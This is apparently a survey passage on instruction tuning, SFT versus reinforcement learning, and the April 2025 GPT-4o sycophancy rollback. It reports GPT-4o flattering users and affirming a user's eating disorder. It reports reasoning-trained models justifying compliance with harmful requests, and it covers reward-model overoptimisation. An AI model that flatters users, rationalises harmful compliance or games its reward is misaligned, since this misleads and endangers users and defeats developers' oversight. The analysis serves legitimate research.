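Average accuracy can hide changes in a model's results on individual questions. On TruthfulQA, scoring GPT-3.5 by its most common result across wordings changed its accuracy by only half a point. But that result differed from the one on the original wording for 16% of questions, and the model's results conflicted across wordings for 31%. For the least consistent combinations of model and test, these shares reached 23% and 47%.

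A few of these changes may come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators judged 92–98% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, to have exactly the same meaning. A few altered questions could produce a drop of about 4 or 5 points in average accuracy. However, Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks, and flawed paraphrases are too rare to explain conflicts in a third of the sets.

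Checks within other studies suggest that newer models' overall behaviour is fairly stable when prompts are reworded. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories about a user, reworded 50 items. Claude 4.5 Sonnet let memories leak into unrelated topics in 36% of cases before the rewording and 34% after. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 68% to 76%, a difference of four items, and GPT-5.2's rate of sycophantic answers stayed at 52%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in what four models chose to attend to first across 262 reworded prompts. Both checks compare overall rates, so they could miss individual answers that flip in opposite directions.

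Reasoning and scale do not reliably solve the problem either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score an action shown in images against a written instruction. Reasoning before scoring made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent when the instruction was reworded, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent. Larger models tended to be less consistent than smaller ones in the same family. Averaging the scores over several wordings helped.

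Newer models rarely lose 10 or 15 points to a new wording, as T0++ and Alpaca did on some tasks, but one correct answer is still weak evidence that a model will answer a rephrased version of the question correctly. These tests changed the wording but not the layout. Faghih and colleagues cite earlier work in which trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 points.

### How far 1,000 examples go

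If instruction tuning mainly elicits abilities a base model already has, a strong base model should need very little of it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from web forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They chose varied requests but kept the answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

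Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

In their main test, crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other models. Ties count in LIMA's favour in the table.

| Opponent | LIMA's answer at least as good (%) |
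|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43 |
| Claude | 46 |
| Bard | 58 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65 |

LIMA's result against text-davinci-003 is striking because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. But the two models also had different base models, so the comparison cannot show that 1,000 good examples improve a model more than human feedback does. A fairer comparison is with the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and the crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA to that as well.

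Smaller experiments support this. In a separate set of live conversations, 36% of LIMA's turns failed to do what the user asked. After the team added 30 sample conversations to the training data, one turn in 46 failed. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on forum answers improved with better and more varied examples, but not with up to 16 times as many. He and colleagues likewise found that most of the gain on unseen tasks came very early. Their Llama 2 model's scores rose from about 15 to more than 35 after 160 training examples.

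Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer. More fundamentally, the hypothesis is about knowledge and ability, which win rates measure poorly.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) demonstrated this with Llama 3 8B in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned one copy on LIMA's data and others on 1,000 examples of a single task, then measured accuracy and GPT-4o's preferences. SubQA questions require the model to combine several facts.

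| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | GPT-4o prefers LIMA copy | GPT-4o prefers task copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the copy that was usually wrong, so a model can achieve a win rate like LIMA's despite a large loss of accuracy.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes and found that errors of style and layout were mostly gone after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. A defender could reply that the extra examples only brought out reasoning that the base model already had. This is hard to rule out, but a defender who argues this can no longer claim that a small set of examples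 is enough in practice. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models is stylistic, but argues that this is less true of reasoning ability.

### Following instructions without training on them

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further by tuning two 7-billion-parameter models on LIMA's answers alone, with each request left blank. They also tuned other copies of the models, each on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from their titles. An automatic judge, which corrected for length, compared each tuned model's answers to general requests with those of the same model tuned on LIMA's full data.

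| Training | Llama 2 (win rate, %) | OLMo (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA's answers without the requests | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training on answers alone cannot teach a model which answer belongs to which request, so the base model must already be able to match them. Hewitt and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the probability a model gives to the right answer to a request with the probability it gives to a good answer to a different request. Untuned Llama 2 gave the right answer a higher probability 80% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned version (77%). The base model lacked a tendency to produce answers of this kind at all.

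The models trained on one task do not fit the simplest version of the format explanation well. When asked how US states got their names, the copy trained on poems wrote ordinary prose. The copy trained on mathematics also answered in prose, though it usually ended with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. Only the copy trained on chess mostly kept to its training format.

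Hewitt and colleagues got Llama 2 to follow instructions without training it, by adjusting its output probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, discouraged repeated words, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 particular words. This version won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one rule lowered its win rate to between 10% and 16%.

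These results are the best evidence for elicitation, and they also suggest how it fits with reading. The ability to connect a request with a suitable answer seems to come largely from pretraining, and quite crude changes are enough to make the model use it. But the evidence covers only everyday requests, and the opponent was a small model tuned on about 1,000 examples. A model that wins only 24% of the time against such an opponent is far from a good assistant. Llama 2's pretraining data may also have contained instructions and answers, though OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, and its results were similar.

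### Teaching new facts

If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, tuning should be a poor way to add more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that tuning is a poor way to add knowledge and can also damage what the model already knows. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S factual questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. To find out which answers it knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and took 17 answers each time. If all 170 were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown.

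They then tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy on test questions peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned both kinds, and test accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

A simple formula describes the effect. If $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned, test accuracy in percent is roughly

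$$36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u.$$

With an even mixture, learning all the known facts and none of the unknown ones gives $k = 0.5$, $u = 0$ and an accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the unknown facts as well lowers accuracy to 36.4%.

The model lost some answers it had known well. After long training on only unknown facts, it was 55.8% accurate on facts it had originally answered correctly every time, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on well-known facts. Stopping early or removing unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Changing the training answer for unknown facts to "I don't know" also avoided most of it, and kept accuracy at 61.8% on the questions the model chose to answer. But the model answered only 56–59% of all questions, so it gave fewer correct answers in total.

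The slow learning supports elicitation, but another result shows that tuning affected how well the model could use what it knew, as well as its style. Training worked best on facts the model knew imperfectly. It gave 69.9% accuracy on other such facts, compared with 60.1% after training on well-known facts, even though the questions and answers had the same form.

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer without relying on its knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but found a different main cause. The new facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar things. To test this, they taught a model invented facts about places that had either realistic names or random codes as names. Both should do similar harm if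 the model were just learning to make things up. Instead, realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while a million facts about random codes caused almost none.

The problem also occurs with ordinary instruction data, though it is smaller. When Kaplan and colleagues tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples, its accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. When they added a penalty for diverging from an earlier version of the model, similar to the KL penalty in RLHF, accuracy rose to 85.2% and the model followed instructions slightly better than after standard tuning.

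## Supervised training and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar inputs

The instruction-tuning experiments measured how well supervised training carries over to new tasks. They could not show whether RLHF carries over better, because InstructGPT and competing academic models were trained on different data. Later studies compared supervised training and reinforcement learning on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training data.

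### RLHF against SFT and best-of-16

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, RLHF starting from the SFT model, and best-of-N sampling, all based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes several answers (16 here) and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-16 involves no reinforcement learning, so it shows what the reward model contributes on its own, but the SFT model has to write 16 answers for each one used.

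They compared the methods on two tasks. For summarisation, they trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons, and used news articles as the out-of-distribution test. For instruction following, they took models released by the AlpacaFarm project and tested them on three sets of requests. The first was machine-generated in the same way as the training data. The second, AlpacaEval, came from several public collections. The third contained requests with several connected steps, such as listing the contents of a first aid kit and explaining why each item matters. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answer was better than a reference answer.

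Both RLHF and best-of-16 had higher win rates than SFT on every test. Best-of-16 did best on summaries and RLHF did best on instructions.

However, a model can score higher on unfamiliar inputs without generalising better. If one model falls from 60% to 40% and another from 45% to 25%, the first is better throughout, but both lose 20 points. Judged by the size of the drop, the three methods generalised about equally well from Reddit to news and from the training requests to AlpacaEval. RLHF lost clearly less than SFT only on the multi-step requests. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly instead of against a reference, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the in-distribution test, which suggests a small advantage there too.

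The evidence that RLHF generalises better therefore comes mainly from one test set, where longer answers may have helped the RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues note that these models tend to write longer answers. Requests with several steps need longer answers, and GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour length.

A comparison with human raters also leaves the summarisation result uncertain. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary to the reference 8% of the time. Human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. GPT-4's gap amounts to only four articles, so the sample is too small to show whether GPT-4 or the human raters were right.

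Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with the largest of five OPT models, holding out long posts, positive posts or posts from certain forums, and the methods ranked in the same order as on the LLaMA summaries. But they scored the outputs with a separate reward model, which probably favours methods that use a reward model.

### The loss of variety

RLHF also made the outputs more alike. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same text shared many more word sequences than the SFT model's, and were closer in meaning according to a sentence-comparison model. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference.

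Summaries of different texts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. Best-of-16 did not show this loss of variety on the first two measures, so selecting answers with a reward model cannot fully explain it. This evidence comes only from summarisation. Early tests on instruction following showed no clear difference in variety, perhaps because the measures work best on short texts.

Optimizing the RLHF objective should make outputs somewhat less varied, and a stronger KL penalty should reduce this effect. Yet when Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.01 to 1, the outputs became less varied and generally worse. This result, which they do not explain, suggests that training stopped well short of the objective's optimum, because at the optimum a larger penalty could not have moved the model further from its starting point.

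Other work suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant of RLHF that gave more varied answers than the ordinary method on MT-Bench, a general set of questions. GPT-4 also scored the variant's answers higher for all three models tested.

Supervised training can cause the same problem as RLHF. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), very long supervised training reduced the entropy of a model's predictions from 0.184 to 0.024, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%.

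### Changed rules in a card game and a navigation task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) kept the task the same and changed one of its rules. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. After initial SFT, they trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each.

In the card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24, using each value once. With 5, 4, 10 and 7, one solution is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. In the navigation task, the model learned to follow a route by choosing compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Further tests changed the visual input, with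 red cards instead of black ones or routes in other cities instead of New York.

The table gives success rates in percent, except in the navigation rows with changed directions, which give the share of correct steps.

| Test | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, changed values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, changed values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
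| Navigation as text, changed directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, changed directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, changed colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score and SFT lowered every score, but the source of the gap differed between tasks. With changed card values, reinforcement learning added only about 3 points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. In text navigation, most of the gap came from a sharp drop in the SFT model's score, probably because the model kept choosing compass directions.

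The gains also depended on repeated attempts. After each answer, a program returned a reward and a short message about what was wrong, and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning raised the score on changed card values by 6.0 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points with one.

Reinforcement learning made no progress on the card game without initial SFT, because the base model's answers were too long and unfocused. It also failed to restore performance under changed rules when the model had already had too much SFT.

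This last result suggests that the main comparison is ambiguous. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs peaks partway through SFT and then falls. Reinforcement learning mostly recovers the performance lost during later SFT, and rarely beats the best earlier checkpoint. This is a fair criticism of the claim that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, but it is less useful to a developer, who would need examples of the unfamiliar inputs to identify the best checkpoint.

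The training data may matter even more. Every training prompt in the card game gave the same rule, so the SFT model could ignore the rule without making more mistakes in training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes most of the apparent memorisation to such fixed prompts. When the training data included varied prompts and written reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tests. Instruction tuning relies on varied prompts, so SFT's failure after training on a single rule is weak evidence against instruction tuning. However, the copy trained with reinforcement learning saw the same fixed rule, and its performance did not collapse.

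### From a checker to a reward model

A program computed the rewards in both of Chu and colleagues' tasks, so their results are about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and do not carry over to RLHF without further argument. A program that checks card equations is right about every equation, however unusual. But a reward model learns from a limited set of human comparisons, and reinforcement learning may lead the language model to answers that the reward model scores too highly.

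Extending the result to RLHF would require showing that the reward model stays accurate on such answers. Kirk and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence. Their reward model, trained only on Reddit summaries, predicted human choices correctly 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries. Human raters also agree with each other less often on the news summaries, so relative to human agreement, the model may have lost almost no accuracy. But those summaries came from an existing dataset. Summaries from a model trained to get high scores from this particular reward model would be a harder test.

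In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, so four times as much data would halve that limit. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of certain features and that the data cover the important ones. Good coverage can't be taken for granted with unfamiliar inputs.

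### Conditions under which SFT generalised

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that how well SFT generalises depends on training length, data quality and the strength of the base model, challenging the idea that it inherently generalises badly. For their main experiments, they trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, generated the solutions, and they kept only those with correct answers. They then tested the models on other subjects.

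After one pass through the data, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved a lot at mathematics but gained little or got worse elsewhere. This matches earlier findings. When training continued for eight passes, several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and finished above the base model's. The answers became much longer as these scores fell and shorter as they recovered. The model seems to have learned to imitate the length of the examples before it learned to reason well, so an early test would have underestimated how far SFT generalises.

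Repeated training on the same examples helped. With the same number and size of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Variety still helped, since eight passes over all 20,000, with larger steps, gave 63.3%. Clear overfitting appeared only with 16 passes at a constant, high learning rate.

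The next table compares training data for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. LiveCodeBench tests programming and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
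| The same problems, human-written solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown number game, long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions were short and often skipped steps. Training on them lowered every score in the table, including mathematics, and almost halved the programming score. A researcher who used only this dataset would reasonably conclude that SFT doesn't generalise.

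The last row is the most surprising. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, much like in the card game on which Chu and colleagues' SFT model failed. SFT on Countdown solutions with long reasoning, which included trying options, checking them and backtracking, improved the model's mathematics, programming and science. Ren and colleagues didn't change the rules of the game, so the two studies measure different things, but their result shows that SFT on a narrow puzzle can improve performance on other tasks.

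It may also show that the base model already had most of these abilities. Ren and colleagues ran the same experiment on InternLM2.5, which has 20 billion parameters but was weaker at reasoning to begin with, and training on Countdown raised its mathematics score only from 53.7 to 54.5. The base model's strength also mattered within the Qwen3 family. Of the four sizes they trained on the mathematics data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion one gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing very long answers.

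Ren and colleagues also briefly compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better overall, because the total compute differed and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. The SFT model also had the advantage of learning from a stronger model's solutions, while the GRPO model learned from its own attempts.

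The long-reasoning data that broadened the models' reasoning ability also made all three main models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect. The model trained on long reasoning justified complying in 67.3% of its responses, for example on the grounds that the request was "for educational purposes". The figure was 31.0% for the model trained without the long reasoning and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training taught the models to persist in getting round obstacles, and that they came to treat refusal as an obstacle too.

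Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, likewise trace much of the gap to data. SFT on a careful mixture of sources did substantially better than SFT on a larger model's answers alone. SFT also generalised much better when the model was trained on as many correct solutions as in reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified model in which each question has $K$ possible methods of solution. When $K$ is large, reinforcement learning generalises to all of the methods, while SFT is guaranteed to generalise only to those that account for at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers. With 1,000 methods and natural logarithms, that share is about 14%, so at most six methods could reach it. The exact threshold is unlikely to apply to a real model, but the result illustrates why a dataset with only one way of solving each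 problem is a weak test of SFT.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The leading explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage concerns where the training answers come from. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the two methods side by side. On average, each training step moves the parameters in these directions:

$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \text{RL: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

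Here $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change that makes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely, and $r$ is the reward. The answer $y$ comes from the training set $D$ in SFT and from the model $\pi$ in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model would write the reference answer once in 1,000 attempts. SFT trains on that answer directly. Reinforcement learning rarely samples it, so even with a reward of 1, the answer contributes only a thousandth as much to the average step as it does in SFT. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens good answers that the model already gives fairly often. This also explains why it failed on Chu and colleagues' base model, which hardly ever produced an answer that earned a useful reward.

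Copying also leaves a model unprepared for its own mistakes. An SFT model trains on correct text but has to continue from whatever it has written. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes 50 steps without an error only 36% of the time. Its training data may never have shown how to recover from an error. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, including its errors. Chu and colleagues' set-up explicitly had the model practise correcting them, which may be why more attempts led to better generalisation.

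Kirk and colleagues mention another hypothesis, from Goldberg (2023), that SFT can train a model to state things its own knowledge does not support, while RLHF works with answers the model would produce anyway. Kaplan and colleagues traced most of the damage from teaching unknown facts to interference between similar facts, although the damage seems to fit Goldberg's hypothesis.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, link forgetting to the source of the training answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on new tasks with supervised training and with reinforcement learning, using many settings for each. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged the model's older abilities less. The best predictor of the damage was the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task, which measures how much training changed the probabilities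 of the model's answers. The size of the parameter changes did not explain the difference.

Two equally accurate models can differ in how far training has moved them from the original model. Suppose the original gives correct answer A with probability 0.4, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. Ideal reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, which gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. SFT on a dataset that always uses B raises B's probability to 1. Both trained models are always right, but their KL divergence from the original, measured as in the RLHF penalty, is 0.69 nats for the first and 2.30 for the second.

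On this account, reinforcement learning does not itself protect against forgetting, and SFT on A and B in the right proportions would give the same result. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise attribute forgetting to the shift in the model's answers, not to the algorithm. This account could also explain why human-written solutions did harm in Ren and colleagues' experiments, since such text may be far from what the model would write. Ren and colleagues attribute the harm to the poor quality of those solutions, which would explain it equally well.

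### Keeping old abilities and gaining new ones

Many comparisons give only a single post-training score on tasks outside the training data. That score combines how little the model forgot with how well its new learning carries over to those tasks. The two are different, since a model that never changed would forget nothing but also learn nothing.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) also report the scores from before training in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, which helps to separate the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning. They trained two Qwen models on the same data with each method, then tested them on mathematics and general questions.

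| Model and test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ (science questions) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning leads SFT by 46 points on CommonsenseQA entirely because SFT lost most of the base model's ability, while reinforcement learning preserved it without improving it. For Qwen3-4B, the 31-point lead on the same test reflects a gain over the base model. But the base model scored at chance on these five-option questions, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer them at all.

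Shi and colleagues used sparse crosscoders to see what had changed inside the models. A crosscoder is a network that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most features were common to the base and tuned models. SFT quickly added many specialised features that then stayed fixed, while reinforcement learning changed the features less and more gradually. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning keeps the model closer to the original.

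They then looked for features linked to gains. For each task, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right, and selected the features that were more active in the second model. A small set appeared in every task. Disabling these features made the reinforcement learning model significantly worse, and amplifying them improved the base model, even on tasks not used to select them. The improvement in the base model is the stronger evidence, because disabling almost any widely used feature could harm performance. It also suggests that the base model already had these features and that reinforcement learning made more use of them.

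These results don't show that RLHF forgets less than SFT. In the InstructGPT experiments, RLHF without pretraining text lowered few-shot scores on reading and translation well below those of the SFT model it started from. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that were equally good at the new task, whereas InstructGPT's RLHF stage produced answers that people liked much better than the SFT model's. InstructGPT's losses from RLHF also added to any losses from SFT.

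### How far alignment training carries over

When developers train models to behave well, they also need that behavior to carry over to situations the training data don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models and found that the kind of training example mattered a great deal.

Training the models on situations like those in the test improved their scores on the test but not their behaviour in separate audits, much as SFT on one fixed rule helped only with that rule. Training them to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite different from having to act oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's explanation of how Claude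 should behave and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

The result resembles Ren and colleagues' finding that models learned more from worked reasoning than from solutions alone, since the more successful data included reasons or examples of good conduct in a wide range of settings. But a low rate of misbehaviour on one test is limited evidence of how a model will behave once deployed, and this training may still change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

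## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's explanation points to a general weakness of RLHF, which trains a model on what people approve of, because people may approve of answers that are not true or useful.

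### What the update changed

According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to improve the model's default personality, but the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news report, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

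In the reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI combines reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

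As a made-up example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although neither answer's scores have changed.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". The company thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift, but doesn't say how much each change contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI attributed the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the role of the ratings is plausible but unproven.

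### What the tests missed

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of positive user reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

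The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to win users' approval should do well in such a test whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

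### Why more training can lower quality

A reward model only approximates what people want. Reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well under it, some of which score higher than they should. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects quality. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

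Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the model it started from. True quality, measured from the starting model, followed these curves for reinforcement learning and for best-of-N sampling:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much the model gains as it moves away from its starting point, and $\beta$ describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The learned score shows no such decline and eventually rises roughly in proportion to $d$.

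For example, suppose reinforcement learning uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and the learned score rises by one point per unit of $d$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Learned score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.0 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 12.0 | 0.07 |

True quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, or about 4.5. Between distances of 4 and 8, the learned score doubles while quality falls by a quarter. At 12, the model is hardly better than before training, but a developer who saw only the learned score would think training was going very well.

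Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, though the benefit of adding comparisons grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

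The problem also occurs in methods that don't use a reward model. One such method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the quality of the answers. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

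In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels were correct by definition, so all the error came from learning them imperfectly. They point out that real labels can also differ from what people intend. This may well have been true of GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings, since a user can sincerely like a bad answer. Even a reward model that predicted such ratings perfectly would reward flattery.

### Flattery in assistants and in preference data

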